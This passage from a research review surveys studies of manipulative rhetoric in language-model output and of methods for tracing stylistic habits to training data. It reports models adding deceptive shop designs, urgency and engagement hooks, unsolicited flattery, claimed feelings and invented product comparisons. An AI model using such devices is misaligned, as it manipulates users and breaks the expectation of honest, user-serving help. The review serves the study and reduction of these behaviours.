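*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows that the requested part of a site strongly affects the result. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 to generate 1,080 components of shopping sites, requesting 15 kinds of component 72 times each. A third of the prompts included sales goals, a third included usability rules, and the rest included neither. Interaction designers looked for deceptive designs in each component and in the model's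 written explanation of it.

At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the components. The share was 52.5% without added goals and 68.3% with the sales goals. With the usability rules it was 46.7%, which was not significantly lower than 52.5%.

Chen and colleagues found deceptive designs in half of the components generated without a sales goal in the prompt, while Krauß and colleagues found any on only six of their 20 first pages. One reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues counted subtler designs, such as a brightly coloured button or a sign-up form without a privacy policy. Their prompts also asked for components that resembled those of real shopping sites, so even the prompts without added goals tested how models imitate shops, which may differ from the models' default style.

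All 72 banners for current deals contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, but only 5.6% of search panels and 6.9% of order-tracking components did. The same four models produced all of these, so the overall frequency of deceptive designs in their training data cannot explain the difference. The frequency within each type of component could explain it, since real deal banners push offers and real search panels mostly don't. Testing this would require the rate in human-made banners, which Chen and colleagues did not measure. The banner figure also covers every kind of deceptive design, so some of the banners may not have contained an urgency hook.

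### Why the mix differs from human-made shops

Chen and colleagues also compared the mix of deceptive designs in their components with the mix that Mathur and colleagues had found on human-made sites:

| Strategy | Example | Share of designs in model-made components | Share of designs on human-made sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | False urgency or guilt | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| Interface interference | Steering by colour, or hiding information | 63.2% | 5.6% |
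| Forced action | A sign-up form that cannot be closed | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Obstruction | No way to remove an item from the cart | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Sneaking | A rating without the number of reviews | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The models did not appear to follow the web at all, but much of the mismatch could come from the studies' methods. Mathur and colleagues examined only text, so they would have missed most steering by colour and layout. Chen and colleagues studied isolated components without JavaScript, the code that runs most countdown timers. They also suggest that testimonials are more likely to appear on complete pages.

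Even without interface interference, social engineering would make up only 38% of the remaining model-made designs, compared with 96% of the human-made ones. But the models' written explanations, which human-made sites don't have, also affected the count of forced actions, the largest remaining category. For example, an explanation might reveal that a sign-up form would appear over the page and block the customer's way.

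In the complete pages that Krauß and colleagues studied, the mix of deceptive designs was closer to the human one, and social engineering made up more than half of them. Social engineering's share in models' output ranges from 14% to over half, depending on the task and the method. Neither figure shows whether models use urgency more or less often than real shops.

Some of the models' urgency also falls under another category. Their explanations often justified red buttons as a way to "create urgency or excitement". A red button has a similar purpose to an urgency hook, but does not count as one here because it contains no urgent wording. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may favour attention-grabbing designs because these are common in the training data, or simply because they are easy to code. Their study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

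### Teasers at the end of a reply

A chatbot can also press a reader to continue the conversation. After answering the question about kettles, it might add, "Most people make one mistake when they buy a kettle. Want to know what it is?"

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, measured how often models use "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, invitations to return and other tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. This category is broader than urgency hooks, since telling users that the assistant is always available does not press them to act now. The researchers sent 969 opening messages to 26 models without a system prompt, so the hooks cannot have come from an operator's instructions. Of these messages, 322 came from real ChatGPT conversations, and models produced the rest by rewriting other real messages.

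Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in 36.3% of the relevant checks, and in 34.1% when it could use up to 10,000 tokens to reason before answering. These rates don't represent everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages to which older models had given problematic replies, and checked for hooks only where they had reason to expect them.

The verdicts can also change with the wording of the message and the choice of judge. When the researchers reworded two of the messages in three ways each and tested six models, the verdict on engagement hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. On a small sample of replies, people agreed with one another 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, agreed with them 82.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 57.5% of the time.

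Differences between models are more informative, since every model received the same messages and had the same main judge. On engagement hooks, the best and worst models differed by more than 50 percentage points, and Grok 4.7 used the fewest. If the models learned from broadly similar web text, the frequency of hooks on the web, overall or within a genre, cannot explain the gap. Developers do not fully disclose their data, so differences between corpora may contribute.

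Differences between versions of Grok also suggest that developers' choices matter. Across all nine behaviours in the benchmark, the rate fell from 67.3% for Grok 3 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7, released 19 months later. The web is unlikely to have changed that much. But Huang and colleagues did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, so they cannot say which change in training caused the drop.

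People who judge answers for preference tuning could reward such hooks without noticing them, if they react like the participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025). Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios. The participants readily noticed obvious problems, such as a commercial agenda, but often missed manipulation that resembled ordinary politeness or flattery. Some preferred a manipulative reply because they found it comforting or entertaining. The study measured reactions to prepared examples, not how often models produce such replies.

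### Emotional appeals

The most detailed comparison of emotional appeals comes from models that were told to persuade. Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 the main claims of real news articles and asked the models to write propaganda based on those claims. They then used their detectors to compare five techniques in the models' articles with those in human-written propaganda.

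GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear per article as the human writers, and Mistral used about twice as many. Llama did not differ significantly from the human writers. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to group pride) than the humans did, and GPT-4o used about three times as much flag-waving. GPT-4o used name-calling about as often as the human writers, while Mistral used it about half as often and Llama about a third as often.

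Frequency within the genre doesn't explain most of these rates. If it did, each model would have been close to the human rate for every technique, but only a few results fit, such as Llama's use of fear and GPT-4o's use of name-calling. Overall web frequency doesn't explain the rates either, because the same models used the techniques much less in neutral articles. A model's rate evidently depends a great deal on what the user asks for.

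The instructions may have caused some of the excess, because they required an extreme position and a passionate, urgent tone throughout, which human propagandists do not always adopt. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.3, which could have exaggerated an existing tendency to use fear. The detector for appeals to fear agreed only moderately with human annotators.

Post-training probably had an effect too. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write the propaganda, although they had presumably learned from similar web text to the models that complied. Training against insults might also explain why two of the models that complied used so little name-calling, but Jose and colleagues did not test this.

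The neutral articles do not reveal the models' default style either, because their instructions ruled out emotionally charged language. Under these instructions, the models used less loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration than human writers of ordinary news, and about as many appeals to fear. The detector still found more flag-waving in Llama's and Mistral's articles than in human ones, but it also counts harmless phrases such as "our state", so the difference may not reflect real appeals to group pride.

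There is some evidence that models add emotional appeals nobody requested. Chen and colleagues found 47 attempts to make users feel loss or guilt, particularly in components for cancelling a membership. The mildest listed the benefits that would end, which a customer may want to know. More forceful ones included a warning that a customer who later rejoined might not get the promotional price. Mathur and colleagues did not study cancellation pages, so their crawl cannot show how often human designers make such appeals there.

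Huang and colleagues also measured two related habits in ordinary conversation. Averaged over the 26 models, models gave unsolicited praise, which may appeal to a user's pride, in 54% of the relevant checks. On consumer questions, they presented themselves as having feelings in 79% of the relevant checks. A model that claims to love a product might sway a shopper, but neither habit is necessarily an attempt to win agreement. Both rates come from messages chosen to provoke such replies, and neither has a human baseline.

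Li and colleagues found that post-training reduced some emotions in fiction and increased others, so there is little reason to expect all emotional appeals to follow a single trend. A direct test would separately count appeals to fear, pride and pity in models' answers to ordinary requests for advice, such as whether to buy insurance or donate to a charity.

### Selective comparisons

The evidence on selective comparisons is thinnest. No study appears to have measured how often an assistant gives a one-sided answer when a user asks which of two products to buy.

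The shoe-shop experiment comes closest to testing selective comparisons. Half of the participants asked ChatGPT to make customers prefer the shop's own shoe to other brands, which clearly invited such comparisons. The first pages contained none. Across all 20 final pages, Krauß and colleagues found two comparisons based on invented data and two designs that made prices hard to compare. In one table, ChatGPT gave an exact price for the shop's shoe but only a vague range for its competitors. It used visual prominence much more often, 17 times on the final pages. When the researchers repeated five conversations with Gemini and Claude, they found no invented comparisons.

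Chen and colleagues found 24 cases, mostly in product lists, in which a component showed a high rating without the number of reviews. This is selective, because a five-star rating from two customers means much less than one from two thousand. But the products were imaginary, and a developer might add the review counts along with the real data.

Jose and colleagues told their models to use only facts that supported one side, but did not measure what the articles left out. Shi and colleagues mention DarkBench, a set of tests that covers brand bias and uses a model as the judge. A model can favour a brand without comparing it with anything, so the rate of brand bias does not measure how many of the model's comparisons are selective.

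Researchers could measure the device by giving a model a complete list of facts and checking which ones it mentions. Suppose the list contains five points in favour of the expensive kettle and five against it. A simple score for one-sidedness would be:

S = share of favourable points mentioned − share of unfavourable points mentioned

An answer with four favourable points and one unfavourable point would score 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A balanced answer would score about zero, however short it was. The score assumes that the points are of similar importance, since one serious drawback can outweigh several small advantages. Scoring human-written reviews and product pages the same way would provide the missing web rates. Without those rates, researchers cannot tell whether selective comparisons in models' answers follow their overall frequency on the web, their frequency within a genre, or neither.

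### "Not X but Y" across eight genres

Since nobody has measured the three devices across a range of genres, the best available proxy is dramatic self-correction. Boggia prompted three sizes of Claude to write short English texts in eight genres, without mentioning rhetoric. The table compares their rates of "not X but Y" constructions with those in human texts, based on passages of a few hundred words:

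| Genre | Human uses per 10,000 words (passages) | Model uses per 10,000 words (passages) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 (21) | 1.4 (18) | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 (128) | 2.0 (28) | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 (47) | 7.8 (18) | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 (84) | 4.1 (18) | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 (75) | 1.3 (21) | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 (71) | 22.0 (18) | 0.37 |
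| Oratory | 14.9 (19) | 33.5 (17) | 0.03 |
| Promotional text | No data | 26.4 (18) | No test |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the human and model texts did not really differ. Boggia ran seven tests without correcting for their number, and running many tests will produce some small p-values by chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.007 in each genre, and neither oratory nor informal answers meets that threshold.

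Overall web frequency is a poor guide to these results, because a single rate cannot explain a range from 1.3 to 33.5. Frequency within each genre is a better guide, with a correlation of about 0.83 between human and model rates across the seven genres with human data. Models used the construction least in genres such as journalism and encyclopedia entries, where human writers also use it little, and most in essays and speeches. But seven genres is a very small sample, and the high rates in essays and speeches account for much of the correlation.

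Genre predicts the order of the rates better than the rates themselves. In oratory, the models used the construction more than twice as often as human speakers did, and in informal answers about a sixth as often as people did. The excess in oratory came from the larger models. Haiku, the smallest, matched the human rate with 15 uses per 10,000 words, while Sonnet had 37 and Opus 46. If models were only learning the habits of a genre from their corpora, the larger ones should match human speakers at least as well as the smallest does. But there were only 17 passages across the three models, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

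Informal answers resemble an assistant's everyday work more closely than speeches do, so the models' low rate there suggests that a habit can be conspicuous in persuasive writing and still be rare in ordinary advice. Boggia's human sample of informal answers consisted of highly rated ones from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. But the detector's errors could change these comparisons. If its precision in English were the same as in Italian, the rates in informal answers would be close, at about 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people, and the near parity in journalism would become a fourfold excess.

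Boggia's Italian results also make it hard to generalise from one language. In Italian, the same three models had a rate of 39.6 in oratory, against a human rate of about 14, and 56.9 in argumentative essays, against about 12. In English essays, the models were close to the human rate. The Italian human sample for essays came from the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria, so some of the essay gap may reflect changes in Italian prose since then.

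The models' promotional texts had a rate of 26.4 in English, higher than in every other genre except oratory. Without a human sample, it is unclear whether this rate matches the web's or exceeds it.

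## Tracing a stylistic habit to the data that taught it

Even when a stylistic habit is about as common in a model's answers as on the web, the model could have learned it from web pages, example answers or raters. To find the source, researchers have searched training corpora for a pattern, estimated how much each document affected the model, and swapped the training data of two models.

### Searching the corpus for a pattern

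Shaib and colleagues appear to have been the first to search a pretraining corpus for a model's stylistic habits. They looked for syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur across a set of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template (article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun) but hardly any words. They mainly studied OLMo-7B Instruct, whose training data is public. When it summarised film reviews, 97% of its summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 46% of summaries by people.

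To see whether the templates came from pretraining, Shaib and colleagues took a random 10 billion tokens of OLMo's corpus and listed the 50,000 most common six-word sequences of parts of speech. The list included 75% of OLMo's templates but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The templates also ranked much higher, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences. By the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training, OLMo was already much better at predicting text that fit a template than other text.

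The paper's abstract gives the figures as 76% for model-written text and 35% for "human-authored text", but the body compares templates with random sequences. This difference matters because templates are by definition frequent, and sequences that are frequent in one large body of English tend to be frequent in any other. OLMo's templates might therefore have scored nearly as well against a corpus it wasn't trained on. Templates from human summaries would have been a fairer comparison than random sequences, since they are frequent too.

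People also use these templates, but OLMo's summaries were about twice as likely as human ones to contain one. The templates' presence in the corpus doesn't explain this difference. The rate also depended on the task, falling to about 74% when OLMo wrote without instructions. OLMo learned the templates early, which suggests that post-training did not introduce them, though it might have made them more common.

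A search for exact wording can miss a source. When Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the openings of passages that recur in its corpus, it sometimes continued them with the original grammar but different words. For example, it changed one review's "shy, redundant" to "timid, recursive". Counting these near-copies as memorised raised the share of memorised passages from 5.3% to 6.4%. Similarly, if a model learned from "offer ends tonight" and wrote "deal closes this evening", a search for the model's phrase would not find the source.

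For a stricter search, Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens followed a given string in the corpus and how often, then compared these frequencies with the model's predicted probabilities. The comparison used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If "Sale ends" is followed by "tonight" in 30% of cases and "Sunday" in the rest, a model that predicts 40% and 60% is at a distance of 0.1.

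Izzo tested Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on strings chosen to vary widely in length and frequency. For 20% of the strings, the models matched the corpus almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.0056, but for many others the gap was large. Chance in training explains some of this gap, since two models trained on the same data in different orders also differed from each other. But the larger models differed less from each other than from the corpus. The match was poor even for some common strings, especially those with many possible continuations.

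This method would suit stock phrases such as "while stocks last". It is much less useful for longer contexts, because a string of 20 or more tokens rarely occurs twice in a corpus unless someone has copied the passage. A shopper's question about kettles would probably have no exact match.

### A habit that is rare in the training data

A model can also have a conspicuous habit that is rare in its training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 1,000 stories from each of four models for each of five bare requests, such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. About half contained "lighthouse", and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

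Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the eleven words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of OLMo 3. The table gives some of the rates per million words:

| Word | Model stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
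| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |

The models used "Elias" about 900 times as often as novelists did, and 46 times as often as the stories in OLMo's post-training data. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories (just under 4%) contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the dominance of these stories "cannot be explained by prevalence in pre- or post-training data".

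Hamilton and Mimno suggest that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when developers combine it with a powerful tuning method. Many of OLMo's post-training stories are fan fiction or contain adult material. They speculate that if preference tuning steers a model away from copyrighted characters and sex, a lighthouse keeper may be one of the safer subjects left.

The formula for preference tuning shows that such a large increase is possible. Suppose a model used one of the eleven words in 3% of its stories after SFT. To reach 88.3%, preference tuning would have to multiply the odds by about 244. With β at 0.1, this requires a reward gap of 0.55, which corresponds to raters choosing such a story over an alternative 63% of the time. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so it is unknown whether raters did this. Counting the rejected answers too would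 show whether lighthouse stories tended to be preferred.

Frequency might also explain more than these averages suggest. Three-quarters of the post-training stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it, and many of them feature characters from Japanese media, video games or cartoons. The relevant rate is how often a lighthouse appears in answers to a bare request for a story. That rate could be far above 3%, since the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction. Sorting the training stories by prompt would test this, at least for OLMo, the only one of the four models whose data Hamilton and Mimno could examine.

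An urgency hook could likewise be rare in both pretraining and post-training data and still become common in a model's answers.

### Estimating the influence of each document

A direct way to test whether a document taught a model something is to train the model again without it and compare the results. Doing this for every document would require billions of training runs, so researchers estimate the difference instead. Their usual tool is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Let *f* be the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of an urgency hook, and *N* the number of training documents. The estimated effect of leaving out document *i* is:

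change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ measures how the loss on document *i* would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, and ∇f measures the same for the behaviour. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. If the two gradients are unrelated, the document has no estimated influence on the behaviour.

The "Sale ends" example is simple enough to check by hand. If 100 pages contain those words, 30 of them continue with "tonight", and the model's only parameter is the probability of "tonight", training sets that parameter to 0.3. For a page with "tonight", ∇ℓ is −1/0.3, or −3.33. *H* is 0.3/0.3² + 0.7/0.7², or 4.76, and ∇f is 1. Leaving out one such page should therefore change the probability by −3.33 / (4.76 × 100), a fall of 0.70 percentage points. The actual fall is 0.71 points, since 29 of the remaining 99 pages would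 continue with "tonight".

Real models can have billions of parameters, and the Hessian has an entry for every pair of them, so researchers can only approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks rarely reach one, and that the standard fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of leaving a document out. And training twice on the same data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, so an estimate from one run may not hold for another.

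The method required so much computation that it was long limited to small models or small samples of a corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called TrackStar and used it to search all 160 billion tokens that a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on. The search was for passages that had taught the model particular facts, and the paper compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard method of searching by words.

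BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Its top ten results included one for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages affected the model more. One extra training step on a passage TrackStar picked raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25. Many of the influential passages supported the answer only indirectly. For example, one that mentioned a person's birth in Amsterdam supported the answer that their native language was Dutch.

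### Do influence functions find the right documents?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on grammar, in what they describe as the first systematic evaluation for pretraining. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing the pattern. They then considered only test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences were the likely source of the knowledge. A good method should rank the removed sentences among the most influential.

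The results depended heavily on the pattern. When the pattern was "there" with words like "few", as in "There are few cars", 86% of the ten most influential sentences identified by the best method contained it. The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%, while BM25 scored 100%, presumably because "himself" is easy to search for.

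Many of the other sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For two of the four patterns, the rankings were useful only when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a sentence's influence on an ungrammatical version of the test sentence. Their models were small, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training data, and they trained each model only once.

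In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential sentences mattered by deleting them. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained the model again. They did this for five models that differed only in the random choices made in training.

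Deleting the sentences chosen for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This held for all five models and all 15 patterns, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Accuracy on the other patterns hardly changed. For the five patterns with enough examples to compare, deleting the chosen sentences also lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. But accuracy generally fell most on patterns that the models had not learned well in the first place.

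If rhetoric works the same way, deleting every urgency hook from a corpus might leave much of the habit in place. Sales copy without deadlines, or sentences that tell people to act, could still teach a model to pressure its readers. Like reflexives, urgency hooks rely on a few distinctive words, so a word search may find them at least as well as an influence function would. The influence function would be more useful for finding text that teaches the habit without containing any hooks.

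Style may be harder to trace than grammar. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg and had it continue sentences by different authors. To trace a continuation, they trained one copy of the model to make it more likely and another to make it less likely, then looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the copies.

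They judged each method by how much one training step on its top ten passages changed the probability of the continuation. The change was 355% for their method, 56% for TrackStar and 50% for random passages. However, they used TrackStar without one of its adjustments. Their method scored 98% with only the top passage and 471% with the top 20, which suggests that many passages contribute to a style. But the test doesn't separate style from subject. In the example they print, the model continued a battlefield scene, and the top passage was another battlefield scene from the same novel.

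A high influence score does not guarantee that deleting the document will change the habit. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the examples in SFT data by their influence on a model's tendency to say that a question has no reliable answer. Across four models, deleting the top-ranked examples or counting them twice had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples had a strong effect, larger than that of rewriting answers in random examples. Deletion may have had little effect partly because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many habits, whereas Dai and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

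A study of urgency hooks could start with many pairs of shopping answers that are identical except for the hook, and rank training documents by their influence on the difference. Using many pairs would help because tracing a single answer tends to pick out texts that merely share its wording, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence*. They instead trace a trait's direction inside the model. After ranking the documents, researchers would have to retrain the model without the top-ranked ones, which for now is practical only with small models.

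### Swapping the training data

Researchers can also trace a habit to a stage of training rather than to individual documents. One informal method is to compare finished models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that Llama models used no em dashes and DeepSeek V3 used many, and attributes the difference to post-training because the models learned from similar corpora. But even similar corpora can affect models' writing differently, as Mansour and Heckel's classifier showed.

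Cross-tuning separates the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which gave twelve models. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan consists of short answers to a wide range of tasks. Models with the same base should behave alike if a habit comes from pretraining, while models tuned on the same set should behave alike if it comes from the example answers.

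Itzhak and colleagues studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The model's score for that bias is the difference between the average answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. They then checked which models had similar lists of 32 scores.

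They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean more distinct groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, against 0.028 for grouping by example answers and 0.014 for random groups. When an algorithm chose the two groups, the score was also 0.104. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

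But the groups overlapped a great deal. On average, two models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than two with the same base. The example answers also had some effect, which was statistically significant when Itzhak and colleagues compared scores for individual scenarios instead of whole biases. The experiment shows that the base model matters, but OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, so it doesn't establish whether the corpus matters.

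Many of the biases became visible only after fine-tuning. One test measured whether a believable conclusion makes a model more likely to accept a valid argument. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 scored near zero (0.04 and −0.03). After fine-tuning on their original data, OLMo fell to −0.32 and T5 rose to 0.50. When the fine-tuning data were swapped, most models kept the direction of their base model. This resembles the selection account because fine-tuning brought out a tendency whose direction depended on pretraining.

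Cognitive biases resemble stylistic habits in that both show up only across many answers and developers rarely train for either on purpose. But a bias affects which option a model chooses, while a stylistic habit affects how it words almost everything. Every example answer demonstrates a style and few demonstrate anchoring, so example answers should influence style more than they influenced these biases. The experiment also left out preference tuning, which had a large effect on the style of OLMo's fiction in the study by Li and colleagues. The experiment's result is evidence that pretraining can shape habits that appear only later, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much of an assistant's style comes from the web.

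### The same design for urgency hooks

A version for urgency hooks would need two base models that differ only in their corpora, one rich in hooks and one with few. It would also need two sets of example answers, identical except that one includes hooks in some of its shopping advice. Researchers would fine-tune each base model on each set, ask all the resulting models the same few thousand shopping questions, and count the answers with a hook. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

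| Corpus | Plain example answers | Example answers with hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Few hooks | 2% | 10% |
| Many hooks | 3% | 25% |

The richer corpus raises the rate by 8 percentage points averaged over the two columns, and the examples with hooks raise it by 15 averaged over the two rows. Most importantly, the corpus adds only one point when the example answers are plain but 15 when they contain hooks, a difference the averages hide. In this case, the web data would have made the model quick to pick up the device, and the example answers would have determined whether it did.

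If the frequency account is right, the rows should differ greatly in both columns. If the installation account is right, the columns should differ greatly and the rows only slightly. An uneven pattern like the invented one would support the selection account, in which the effect of post-training depends on what the model had already learned.

The researchers would have to repeat each combination with several random seeds, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some seeds gave a bias score near zero while others gave a much higher one. Asking one model more questions cannot reveal this variation. The researchers should also put all the models through the same preference tuning and count again, since the lighthouse stories suggest that a small difference at an earlier stage could become a large one during tuning.

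## Changing the pretraining data

If models learn rhetorical devices from web text, changing that text before pretraining should change how often they use them. Developers could handle a shop page that reads "Only three left, so order your kettle tonight!" in four ways. They could delete it, have a language model rewrite it as a plain description, put a label before it that marks it as sales writing, or leave it alone and add plain buying guides to the corpus. Researchers have tried all four methods, but mainly to reduce toxic language and other harmful behaviour, so applying their results to persuasion is an extrapolation.

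### Deleting documents

Much of the early work concerned toxic language, such as insults and threats. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took a finished GPT-2 model and trained it further on non-toxic web documents. For comparison, they trained another copy on toxic ones. They then generated 25 short continuations of each prompt and used a classifier to check whether at least one was toxic:

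| Prompt | Original GPT-2 | After non-toxic text | After toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 9% | 93% |
| Harmless opening | 48% | 23% | 77% |
| Toxic opening | 88% | 59% | 96% |

Without a prompt, the chance that a single text was toxic fell from about 1.6% to 0.4%, assuming the 25 attempts were independent. The further training reduced toxicity proportionally less when the prompt was toxic. The mixture formula predicts this, as in the example of the deleted marketing pages. But GPT-2 had already learned from toxic text, so the experiment does not show how a model that had never seen such text would behave.

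*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find and delete harmful text before pretraining. The researchers wrote short "trigger phrases" that summed up the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as racist propaganda. A language model then calculated how probable each phrase was as a continuation of each document. A high probability suggests that the document expresses similar views. They deleted the documents that scored above a threshold, which made the dataset 3.7% smaller. Models trained on the rest had a lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text, or on text filtered only with a list of banned words.

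The same method could find urgency hooks with a phrase like "Order now, before it's too late," but it would have to score later parts of each document too. Ngo and colleagues scored only the beginning, and the call to action on a sales page often comes at the end.

Deleting marketing pages at random leaves the rate of urgency hooks within the genre unchanged. If developers delete only the pages that a classifier flags for hooks, that rate falls from *p* to:

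p′ = p(1 − sensitivity) / [p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

Suppose 40% of product pages contain a hook, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.95. Removing the pages it flags would lower the share with hooks to 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.57), or about 12%. This is a large reduction, but a corpus that started with a billion product pages would still contain 76 million with hooks.

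Some developers already try to remove advertising from pretraining data. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes an English web corpus that still contained a lot of promotional text after initial filtering. To remove more of it, the developers trained a classifier on documents that annotators had labeled as advertisements or other text. But a brief search of the preprint literature found no experiment in which researchers deleted promotional text and then measured a model's style, although one may exist.

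Myntti and colleagues trained models that could help fill this gap. Each has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens from a single genre, such as advertising and commercial sites, instructions or opinion. They scored the models only on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Someone could generate a few thousand texts from each model and count the urgency hooks, which would take far less compute than training new models.

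The model trained on commercial text scored poorly on the benchmarks, but adding opinionated text to a mix of instructions and descriptions raised scores considerably. Developers who chose data by these scores would therefore discard advertisements and keep reviews and sermons, although all three are forms of persuasion.

### Why facts are easier to delete than a style

Deleting pretraining data has worked best for removing specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. In the strictest version, they deleted every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models performed much worse on questions about the deleted subject, scoring no better than chance on one type of test,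 with no apparent loss of other abilities. Further training was also much less effective at restoring the knowledge in these models than in models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it.

A persuasive style is harder to filter out. A technical fact about a virus may appear in a few thousand documents, so a strict filter can catch nearly all of them. Urgency hooks appear on millions of pages. If they are like the grammatical patterns that Dai and colleagues studied, a model could also learn them partly from text that contains no such hooks.

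A style is also easier than knowledge to restore after it has been removed from the pretraining data. A few example answers could show a model how to press a customer to buy, but they could not teach it virology. The prompt can also supply what was removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about the deleted subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and a user who pastes in an advertisement likewise gives the model a style to copy.

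In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that deleting documents from pretraining data works against precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity, which require no such knowledge. They also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. Urgency hooks, such as invented deadlines, take no specialist knowledge to write, so they probably respond to deletion more like toxicity than like knowledge of virology. This is a guess, since the paper did not test style.

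### Adding text of the wanted kind

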